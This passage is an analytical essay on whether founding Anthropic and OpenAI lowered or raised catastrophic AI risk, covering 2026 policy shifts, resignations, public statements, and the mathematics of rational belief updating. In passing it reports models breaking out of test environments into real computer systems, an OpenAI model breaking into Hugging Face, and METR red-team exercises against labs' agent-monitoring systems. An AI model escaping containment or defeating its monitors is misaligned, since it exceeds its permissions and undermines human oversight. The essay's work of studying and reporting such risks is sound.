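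He argued that frontier companies can do some useful things that few others can, such as studying alarming behaviour in the newest models, setting an example for the industry, and supporting regulation with inside knowledge, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He judged that these benefits outweighed its contribution to the race and to faster progress. He felt worse about the AI landscape of 2025 when he pictured it without Anthropic.

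He acknowledged that the weak spot in this thought experiment is what Anthropic's staff, who included much of the safety community's talent, would have done otherwise. If they would have done good work at other companies, in government or in nonprofits, the world without Anthropic looks better than it first appears. He was also wary of arguments for the company that relied on it doing the right thing at crippling commercial cost.

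Carlsmith still put the chance that the kind of technology Anthropic was building would destroy humanity's future at 10 percent or more. He thought that no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence and that a wiser world would not let any of them build it. He also said he would have taken the job even if he thought Anthropic was doing net harm, provided his own work there did good. He planned to accept shares in the company for the time being and acknowledged that they could bias him. A sceptic can discount his verdict for that reason, though Carlsmith had published his main views on AI risk before he joined.

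Another critic in the same community reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that founding a "safety-first" company that then competed on capabilities brought dangerous AI so much closer that nothing Anthropic did afterwards could make up for it. The critic admitted that this wasn't an attempt at a balanced analysis. Carlsmith and this critic agree that Anthropic sped up AI development, but disagree about how much and about how valuable its safety research is. The critic saw no breakthrough in that research big enough to justify the speed-up, and doubted that anyone could control such systems well enough anyway. Carlsmith was counting on many useful actions, a lot of them still in the future, rather than on a breakthrough.

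### February 2026

Three months later, events tested Carlsmith's worry about commercial cost twice in one month, with opposite results.

On 24 February Anthropic replaced its scaling policy and dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained why. The original plan had partly worked, since the policy had led the company to build better filters against weapons-related requests and other developers had adopted similar frameworks. But Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would provide evidence clear enough to persuade governments and rivals to act, and this mostly hadn't happened. Its models now passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. The results of a long laboratory trial with human participants were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful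 models had come out by the time it finished. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for any single company to put in place. RAND, a research institute, had judged that defending a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The central argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer pauses and the rest don't, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore committed to some measures whatever its rivals did, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections. It made the more demanding measures recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It also added a public roadmap of nonbinding safety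 goals and a risk report every three to six months.

This argument takes a favourable verdict on Anthropic's founding for granted, because it assumes that the world is safer with the company at the frontier than behind it. People who believe that will find the revision sensible, while those who think Anthropic mainly speeds up the race will see a company using its own importance as a reason to break a promise. The revision can't help decide which side is right, because they disagree about the assumption behind it.

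Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, changed their minds within weeks. At first they were rather negative, chiefly because dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it more closely and comparing three options. Anthropic could keep the commitment, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to understate how much its own models added to the danger. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the third option. They hadn't expected Anthropic to pause anyway, so the change was a much smaller loss to them than to someone who had. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the added transparency, and they criticised Anthropic for not campaigning harder for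 regulation if it really thought collective action was the problem.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had not previously approved of Anthropic. She thought it had focused too much on future catastrophes from the start and too little on the harm chatbots already do, and that it was now dropping a "veneer of safety". Her complaint is barely relevant to whether Anthropic raised or lowered the risk of catastrophe, because she objects to judging the company mainly by that.

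That same month Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*, the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei said the company had never objected to particular military operations. Altman then announced that OpenAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on its classified network. Anthropic was still fighting the government in court over its restrictions that November, according to The National.

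Anthropic stood to lose a great deal by refusing, so the refusal is some of the best evidence that the company will sometimes put its principles ahead of its income. Carlsmith had doubted whether he could rely on it to do that. But the military still got a frontier model elsewhere, so the refusal may have changed little outside Anthropic. It would count in favour of the founding if it made other companies or legislators more willing to set such limits.

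Also in February, Mrinank Sharma, who led research on Anthropic's safeguards, resigned. Some people cited his resignation as further evidence against the company. But it is a poor basis for any verdict on Anthropic, because the letter that Gizmodo quotes describes "a whole series of interconnected crises" facing the world, with AI and bioweapons only two among them.

### The summer and the resignation

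In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. A copy of the signatures saved by akrolsmir (2026) lists 533 people from Anthropic, nearly half the total, and 330 from OpenAI. The same summer, Anthropic and OpenAI announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Both companies paused some testing while they added safeguards.

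The largest group of people asking for a slower pace came from Anthropic, and so did one of the incidents that made a slower pace seem urgent. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). He said they cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

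Hubinger, who by then led Anthropic's alignment science, replied publicly and agreed with most of what he had said. He confirmed that people at the company really believed AI could kill everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he thought the risk from current models was low. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that he added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. But he believed Anthropic was "trying its best".

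Coxon and Hubinger had both worked at Anthropic, and they described the danger in much the same way. Coxon judged companies by whether they behaved as the danger required, and he thought none in the race did. Hubinger asked whether Anthropic was doing what it could in a race it couldn't stop by itself. Coxon acknowledged that some developers carried on because they felt locked in a race with people they considered less responsible, but he didn't accept this as an excuse.

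On 12 September, a few days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for AI development to slow down. Altman and Musk said they agreed, and President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quoted an Anthropic spokesperson asking for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace its releases together. A supporter could reasonably say that such a call carries more weight when it comes from the head of a leading lab, and that this is part of the case for having founded one. But Altman and Musk gave up nothing by agreeing on social media, and Amodei was asking for everyone to slow down at once, which was consistent with the policy Anthropic had adopted in February.

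### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises the big labs, published a list of nine things that made him wonder what sort of company Anthropic was. Amodei replied at length. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced much of their exchange, which is the fullest public argument about Anthropic's record so far.

Calvin's first four items concerned speed: an in-house chip design team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, the claim that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI development tasks, and heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research. Two more, the February revision and a separate compliance framework, concerned rules. Calvin thought the framework contained nothing binding about models used only inside the company. He also cited a letter to Congress that attributed Claude's break-ins to a misconfiguration (an explanation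 Anthropic later backed away from), a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a draft federal bill that would have overridden many state AI laws.

Amodei answered with his own list of things that had lost Anthropic money or political goodwill in the past year. Anthropic had backed SB 53, a California law that makes frontier developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and had argued for a stronger version. Its filters against biological weapons also blocked many harmless requests. Biologists joked about them, and competitors sometimes advertised their models as more permissive. Anthropic had a new class of models, Mythos, by February but offered them only to selected partners for cyberdefence until June. Amodei had argued in public that the government should be able to block the release of a model. He also listed the dispute with the Pentagon, support for controls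 on chip exports to China, a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, and long public reports on the risks of its models.

The two men hardly disputed each other's facts. Amodei admitted that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes, and Mowshowitz reads him as conceding that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the remark and the draft bill better. Amodei conceded nothing on the first four items because he regards them as part of the strategy, which he calls a "race to the top". In his view, Anthropic raises the standard for everyone by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and this works far better from the frontier than from behind it. Calvin lists the chips and the computing deals as signs that Anthropic is racing, while Amodei thinks a company without them couldn't influence the others.

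The draft bill shows how narrow such a disagreement can be. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the aim was to let the Commerce Department, supported by an independent evaluator, ask a federal court to block a dangerous model with poor safeguards. Calvin thought the bill set an enormously high bar for the government to clear. Cimino also said that Congress should override state law only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, agreed with that principle but replied that the bill didn't provide such a standard.

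Most items on both lists are about Anthropic's conduct. An item also bears on the founding if it changed risk in a way that would not have happened without the company.

| Item | Raised by | Bearing on the founding |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing deals | Calvin | Counts against it if they add to the industry's total, less so if rivals would have bought the same capacity |
| AI used to speed up AI research | Calvin | Counts against it if Anthropic is pulling the frontier forward |
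| Weaker scaling policy | Calvin | Mostly conduct, unless rivals weaken theirs in response |
| Letter to Congress, "second place" remark | Calvin | Conduct only |
| Draft federal bill | Calvin | Conduct, until Congress passes something like it |
| Support for SB 53 | Amodei | Counts for it if the law would otherwise have been weaker or failed |
| Filters against biological weapons | Amodei | Mostly conduct, since without Anthropic there would be no Claude to filter |
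| Delayed release of Mythos | Amodei | Cuts both ways |
| Dispute with the Pentagon | Amodei | Mostly conduct, unless others follow |
| Support for chip export controls | Amodei | Counts for it if the lobbying changed policy and the policy reduces risk |

Amodei said that waiting on Mythos probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months, and that many companies used the time to secure their systems. A less careful leader might not have provided that benefit. But the lead also means that nobody else had such a model yet. Without Anthropic, one might not have existed until months later, unless the same researchers had built it somewhere else.

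Mowshowitz, who finds Anthropic frustrating, agreed with Amodei that these choices had been costly, but suspected that circumstances had forced some of them. He also gave perhaps the best short explanation of why informed people disagree so much about the company. If making AI safe is hard but achievable for a competent lab that cares, Anthropic looks very good. If it is much harder, Anthropic can be the best company available and still fall far short, and the outlook is grim whichever company leads. The lists can't settle this because nothing on them measures how hard alignment is.

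### The share offering

Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in the largest offering ever, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Both critics and defenders could cite its filing. Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a warning few companies would give about their own product. It also told them about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, giving Anthropic a possible advantage over competitors, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about self-improving AI while boasting of it to investors. But a company that holds both beliefs arguably ought to disclose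 both.

The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, had published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company", that it races to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and that it uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the statement as a challenge to the gap between Anthropic's branding and its conduct. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) lists the organisers' three charges: Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a strength, dropped its commitment to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. The last charge seems to conflict with Amodei's claim about SB 53, but both can be true because California has considered more than one such bill.

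More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed, as did Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that the signers "disagree on almost everything" but all saw the danger in a company convinced that its own dominance serves the greater good.

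A coalition this broad is strong evidence that distrust of Anthropic has spread, but its members can't share a verdict on the company's founding. Soares thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone and Verdon wants more of it sooner, so they are unlikely to agree on whether Anthropic has raised the risk of catastrophe. They can agree that it doesn't live up to its branding. The statement also contains no comparison with a world without Anthropic, and its signers accuse the company's rivals of racing too. We also can't tell from the signatures how many signers once thought well of Anthropic.

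Anthropic did not immediately answer The National's request for comment. When Nolan wrote about the split ten days after the statement, a spokesperson repeated the argument Amodei had made to Calvin, that the company had tried to start a race to the top on safety and remained true to its vision.

The harshest judgment in Nolan's article came from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Even if they are right, founding Anthropic could still have reduced the overall risk. Suppose there is a 6 percent chance that Anthropic causes a catastrophe and a 4 percent chance that somebody else does, for a total of 10 percent. If a less careful company would have led in Anthropic's place, with a total risk of 12 percent, founding Anthropic lowered the risk by two points. If the total without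 Anthropic would have been 8 percent, founding it raised the risk by two points.

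## How often should a well-founded verdict change?

Someone who has changed their mind about Anthropic three times may be following the news carefully or overreacting to it. We can't tell which from the number of changes. It helps more to know how large they were and how much there was to learn in the meantime. Measuring the changes requires a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A person with a credence of 0.6 that OpenAI's sign is positive thinks the lab probably lowered the risk of catastrophe, but wouldn't be very surprised to be wrong.

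### Why nobody should expect to drift

If your credence that the lab did more good than harm is 0.6 today, and you expect another year of news to lower it to 0.4, then you already believe that the evidence overall supports a lower credence, and you should lower it now.

*Beliefs Across Time*, Denain and Steinhardt's lecture notes on forecasting, describes a forecaster who announces an 80 percent chance of Friday rain every Monday and cuts it to 20 percent every Tuesday. Both numbers can't be right, because it would have to rain on 80 percent of those Fridays and also on 20 percent of them. Another forecaster says 50 percent every Monday, then watches the weather report and moves to 60 percent in half the weeks and 40 percent in the other half. This forecaster changes their mind every week and can still be accurate on both days, because on Monday they can't tell whether they will go up or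 down. Mathematicians call a sequence like this, whose expected next value is always its present value, a martingale.

The rule is about averages, so your credence can still be much more likely to move in one direction than the other. Suppose your credence is 0.8 that a lab will keep a certain promise for the next several years. If the lab keeps it through the coming year, your credence will rise to 0.9, and if the lab breaks it, your credence will drop to zero. For your expected credence to stay at 0.8, the chance of a broken promise this year has to be one in nine. Your trust will therefore usually grow slowly and occasionally collapse, so a sudden loss of faith in a lab after years of mild approval can be sensible.

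Carlsmith noticed that many people became much more worried about AI after trying a new model such as GPT-4. He thought this could make sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so much so soon. But people who had expected it had no reason to wait for the release to start worrying. Similarly, anyone who was sure in 2019 that commercial pressure would weaken OpenAI's caution should have judged the company more harshly then, instead of a little more harshly with each resignation.

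Drift can also depend on where a person starts. If every story about Anthropic makes its admirers admire it more and its critics more critical, you can predict how people will update from their earlier opinions alone. *Martingale Score* (2025), which proposes a test for this habit in language models, calls it belief entrenchment.

### A budget for changing your mind

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2021, worked out how much a rational person's credence should move in total. They measure movement by squaring each change in credence and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty at a credence of p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1. For a rational person, whatever kind of news arrives,

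expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the credence goes from p to q in one step. The movement is (q − p)² and the fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first and simplifying leaves

(2p − 1)(p − q)

Before the news arrives, p is known, so 2p − 1 is too. Because the credence is a martingale, q equals p on average, and the whole expression averages zero. The same is true of every later step, so the two totals match on average over any stretch of time. If the person ends up certain of the answer, no uncertainty remains, and the expected movement is p(1 − p), where p is the starting credence.

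In their example with two fair coins, the chance of two heads starts at 0.25, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the credence drops to 0, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the credence rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16. Both cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

The starting uncertainty limits how much a well-founded verdict should move on average. If a person starts at a probability of 0.5 and will end up certain, the squares of the changes in their probability should add up to 0.25 on average. A swing from 0.6 to 0.4 adds 0.04, so about six of them reach that total. A swing from 0.52 to 0.48 adds only 0.0016, so it takes about 156. Both swings turn "probably good" into "probably bad", but the larger one adds 25 times as much.

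A typical person should make far fewer swings than that, because reaching certainty uses most of the budget. The first move, from 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.4, uses 0.01, and the final move, from 0.6 to 1 or from 0.4 to 0, uses 0.16. That leaves 0.08, enough for two large swings on average.

Now suppose the question will never be fully settled, and the credence will end at either 0.3 or 0.7. Uncertainty then falls only from 0.25 to 0.21, so the budget is 0.04, or one large swing. The table gives the counts for both cases. The averages assume the credence moves smoothly and would be lower if it moved in jumps.

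| Swing | Cost | Number that fit if the answer becomes certain | Average number | Number that fit if the credence ends at 0.3 or 0.7 | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.04 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.52 to 0.48 | 0.0016 | 156 | 12 | 25 | 4.5 |

Verdicts on the lab's founding probably belong in the right-hand columns for now. Nobody can observe the world without the lab, so years of news about it may leave a sensible person somewhere in the middle. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and also refused the Pentagon's terms. If someone's probability that the founding did more good than harm fell from 0.6 to 0.4 after the first decision and returned to 0.6 after the second, their squared changes would add up to 0.08 in a month. That is twice the total expected over the whole life of a question that will only ever reach 0.3 or 0.7. Someone who went from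 0.52 to 0.48 and back would also have reversed their verdict twice, but their squared changes would add up to only 0.0032, which is not unusual.

So the size of a person's flips is much better evidence of whether they are thinking well than the number of flips. Large, repeated swings suggest overreaction when the question is barely closer to being resolved. A single large move doesn't, if the person learned something important, such as how hard alignment is.

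### How real forecasters do

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to nearly 600,000 probability estimates that 3,408 volunteers gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The estimates moved about 20 percent more than the volunteers' fall in uncertainty justified. Careless reporting is unlikely to explain this, since the random errors would have to be implausibly large. Excess movement also seems to be a personal trait. Among volunteers who gave more estimates than average, those whose estimates moved too much in the first half of the year strongly tended to show the same pattern in the second half (a correlation of 0.71).

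Betting odds came much closer to the ideal. Across about 286,000 sporting events on the exchange Betfair, the odds moved 4.6 percent too much, or about 1 percent too much when Augenblick and Rabin excluded very small trades. By contrast, Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the test to a national survey of American workers and found that expectations about their own wages moved about five times as much as the fall in uncertainty justified.

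People sometimes underreact to evidence, though. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked which deck it came from. When the decks were very different, the card was strong evidence, and people changed their beliefs too little. When the decks were nearly alike, people treated the card as about twice as informative as it was. The paper's explanation is that people can usually tell which conclusion a piece of news supports but are unsure how strongly, so they treat all evidence as moderately strong.

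The same pattern appeared in financial markets. Months before options on the American stock market expired, the daily news carried little information about the final result, yet prices swung back and forth. In the last two weeks, when the news was more informative, the excess movement disappeared or reversed.

News about AI labs resembles news from the early period more than news from the last two weeks. A resignation or a product launch is usually obviously good or bad for the lab's reputation, but it is very weak evidence of what would have happened without the lab. If people behave as they did in these studies, they will change their verdicts too much in response to such news, and perhaps too little if decisive evidence ever arrives.

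How strongly people react to new evidence also seems to depend on the kind of question. *The Inference‐Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026) reports that people given the same evidence reacted too little when inferring a hidden fact and too much when forecasting a future result. A verdict on a lab's founding involves both tasks. For OpenAI, we have to infer whether it started a race and forecast whether that race will end in catastrophe. I expect the forecast to cause more of the swings in the verdict, but no one has tested this on verdicts about labs.

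### What one person's history can show

The budget is an average over many possible histories, and any single history can exceed it by luck. Augenblick and Rabin proved that a rational person who starts at 0.5 has less than a 5 percent chance of making squared changes in belief that total more than about 2.07, and they suspect the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. Even the lower figure equals more than 30 swings between 0.6 and 0.4, and hardly anyone has published enough opinions about OpenAI to exceed it.

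Counting large swings gives a sharper test. Denain and Steinhardt explain a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob that limits how often a rational credence can cross a wide gap, however gradually it crosses. The chance of n or more swings between 0.4 and 0.6 is at most (2/3)ⁿ, or about 4 percent for eight swings. If the credence can never leave the range from 0.3 to 0.7, the bound falls to (1/3)ⁿ, which is about 4 percent for only three swings.

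Neither test detects people who change their views too little. Someone who has held the same view of OpenAI since 2015 may have judged correctly that nothing since then was informative, or may have stopped paying attention. Someone who ignores half the news can also pass, because their credence changes just as a rational person's would if that person had never seen that half.

The result also applies only to probabilities, and some verdicts, such as Carlsmith's on Anthropic, depend on the size of the benefits and harms too. Suppose a lab has a 91 percent chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and a 9 percent chance of raising it by nine points. On average, it lowers the risk by 0.1 points. If those chances shift to 89 and 11 percent, it raises the risk by 0.1 points on average, so a small change in the probabilities reverses the verdict. Someone who judges labs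 this way can reverse their verdict often without overreacting, especially if they think the worst cases are very bad.

### A crowd is not a person

Mathematics limits how much prices can fluctuate in a well-run prediction market, where people bet on whether something will happen and the price works as a shared estimate of the probability. Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, points out that it can't limit how much opinion polls fluctuate, any more than it can limit fashions in popular music.

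His example is the race for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination, in which one candidate after another surged and faded, a pattern commentators thought was unusual. Suppose a bettor spends $20 on a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins, does this for every candidate whose price reaches $20, and sells if the price falls to $10. The winning bet makes $80, and each collapse loses $10. If the prices are fair, the profits and losses cancel on average, so there should be about eight collapses. There were seven, so betting prices moved about as the theory predicts, even if the polls were wild.

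For AI labs, we mostly have the equivalent of the polls. If half of a community thinks there is a 70% chance that a lab did good and the other half thinks there is a 30% chance, the mood can swing from approval to alarm when the second half starts talking, as partly happened with OpenAI. Such a swing isn't evidence that anyone overreacted.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

People also change their verdicts on a decision when they learn its result, even if the result is no evidence of how good the decision was. Psychologists call this outcome bias. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which students read about medical decisions or gambles and how they turned out. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. In the first study, 20 students each rated 15 medical decisions and gave higher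 ratings to the ones that ended well.

Twenty people is a small sample, and since each saw both good and bad endings, some remembered and repeated their earlier ratings. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the study with 692 people online and showed each only one ending. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. Either he or his physician decided to go ahead, and the operation either succeeded or failed. Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

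| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The decision and its odds were identical in every case. Most participants said they should take the outcome into account, but the 44 who said they shouldn't, or probably shouldn't, also rated the decision higher after success (1.71 on average) than after failure (0.96). The replication used a single medical story. Nobody rated the decision without hearing the outcome, so we can't tell whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

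With labs, this bias would show up as ex ante verdicts that change with the news. Anyone who thinks Open Philanthropy was wrong to buy its seat on OpenAI's board just because Altman returned may be showing this bias. People may also judge a lab's founders more harshly than most people whose gambles fail. Participants judged the physician more severely than the patient after a failure, but not after a success, and the founders are more like the physician because they took a risk on everyone else's behalf.

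It is sometimes reasonable to judge a decision partly by its outcome. The participants in these studies knew the odds, so the result of the operation gave them no further evidence about whether the decision was sound. Outsiders don't know everything OpenAI's founders knew in 2015, so a bad result is some evidence that the founders ignored a warning or never looked for one. That evidence is weaker the more often careful people would have got the same result.

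A related error is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once we know it happened. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch found in *Looking back on the London Olympics* that hindsight and outcomes affect people's judgments of a decision independently, so correcting for one may leave the other in place. Hindsight bias is especially troublesome for verdicts on a lab's founding, because it can make an AI race look easier to foresee than it was.

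Documents from the time, such as Alexander's and Hoffman's warnings of a race, are the best protection against hindsight bias. But choosing only the warnings that came true introduces the same bias. A fair check would also count the predictions that look worse now, including Hoffman's view that OpenAI's research probably wouldn't lead towards superintelligence.

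## Which parts of the question can be settled, and when?

Some facts about these labs are already public, such as which rivals copied Anthropic's scaling policy. Others are in company files, and a few won't exist for years. These facts are easier to weigh one channel at a time, because a fact that settles one channel may be irrelevant to another. But we first need a way to decide how much any single event should change our verdict.

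### How much one event is worth

Suppose a lab weakens a safety promise. People who think the lab does more harm than good will say they saw it coming. But a lab that does more good than harm might weaken a promise too, because it has similar rivals and investors. An event tells the two hypotheses apart only if one of them predicts it better. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the event if the lab is net good (its sign is positive), divided by its probability if the lab is net bad. Bayes' rule then gives

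odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone has a credence of 0.60 that a lab is net good, which makes the odds 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. The lab then does something that had a probability of 0.5 if it is net good and 0.7 if it is net bad. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, so the odds fall to about 1.07 and the credence to about 0.52. The critics predicted the event better, but it should lower the credence by only about eight percentage points.

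The result would be the same with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.07, because only the ratio matters. Even a shocking event may provide almost no evidence about whether a lab is good or bad, if it was equally unlikely in both cases.

### Norms

The spread of scaling policies is the best-documented effect that either lab has had on its rivals. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write similar ones, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR counted twelve companies with published policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the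 Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had produced narrower documents.

Anthropic shares the credit for this. METR made its own public case for such policies in the same month as Anthropic's first version, as its *Updates* page records. At the Seoul summit, companies more generally promised to do what a few were already doing.

The number of policies overstates how much of them remains. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026, and other companies have loosened theirs. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023 (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for that framework in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team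 remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A committee of British MPs heard that companies use different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their systems meet them.

Even so, one of these policies does seem to have slowed a company down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons why the company tightened its safeguards in August: an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and there was early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. If Anthropic's example helped produce that framework, Anthropic deserves some credit for what OpenAI did. More cases like this would be better evidence of the norm's value than more companies signing up to it.

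Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, as Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A useful test will be whether the body can hold a member to a rule the member wants to drop.

### Laws

The labs have left a fairly full public record on legislation. In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments in a letter that July. It wanted the state to penalise companies for catastrophes rather than for inadequate precautions beforehand, and it asked legislators to drop a proposed new agency. Legislators made several of the changes, and in August Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits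 probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

Critics who accuse Anthropic of weakening safety bills have a reasonable argument, and so does Amodei when he cites SB 53, the milder California law that followed in 2025. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. In August, OpenAI had written to Newsom asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had joined certain federal or European arrangements.

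New York's RAISE Act was similarly diluted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53, and both companies expressed support. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigned against the act's sponsor, Alex Bores. Brockman gave the money personally, so it isn't strictly part of OpenAI's record.

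The record in Washington is thinner, and part of it became public only through a leak. Anthropic's leaked 2026 draft was a variation on an existing proposal, the Frontier Act. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than the act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. He also says OpenAI has stopped supporting controls on chip exports to China, which Anthropic still backs. At the end of November, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

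The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a little-known federal agency, already tests some of the companies' models. Its former leader, Conrad Stosz, told the Associated Press that the companies aren't asking for more oversight from the agency, but want to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*).

We can say now what each lab supported in public, but not yet what difference that support made. Legislators and their staff may eventually reveal whether SB 53 would have been weaker without Anthropic's support. We will need years of enforcement to know whether the law works. The Congress that convenes in January 2027 could pass a federal law, and its text would show which of the labs' requests Congress adopted.

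### Research

Researchers publish most safety methods, so it is fairly easy to see which ones other companies use. Training on human feedback is now standard for chatbots. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an influential version of it together in 2017, so DeepMind might well have continued this work without OpenAI.

A more recent case is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. Anthropic reported in October 2023 that it worked on a small language model. Within a year, rivals had taken up the idea, with OpenAI applying it to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind releasing a free collection of autoencoders for its Gemma models. But they would probably have had it without Anthropic, because Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, working elsewhere, had posted much the same method a few weeks before Anthropic did.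 The tool has also made less practical difference than rivals hoped. In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on it after a simpler method proved better at spotting harmful requests.

OpenAI and Anthropic also ran safety tests on each other's models in 2025. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) recommends this kind of cooperation, along with sharing accident reports and agreeing to pause together. Both labs have let METR attack the systems they use to monitor their own AI agents, in three-week exercises that each found new vulnerabilities. Their founders' motives may not explain this openness, since Google and Meta also took part in early 2026 when METR assessed the danger of AI agents going rogue inside companies.

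Nobody can yet say whether any of this research will prevent a catastrophe, because a method that controls today's models may fail on much more capable ones. Outsiders will also have trouble learning which methods companies use in their products, since companies don't have to publish that.

### Conduct under pressure

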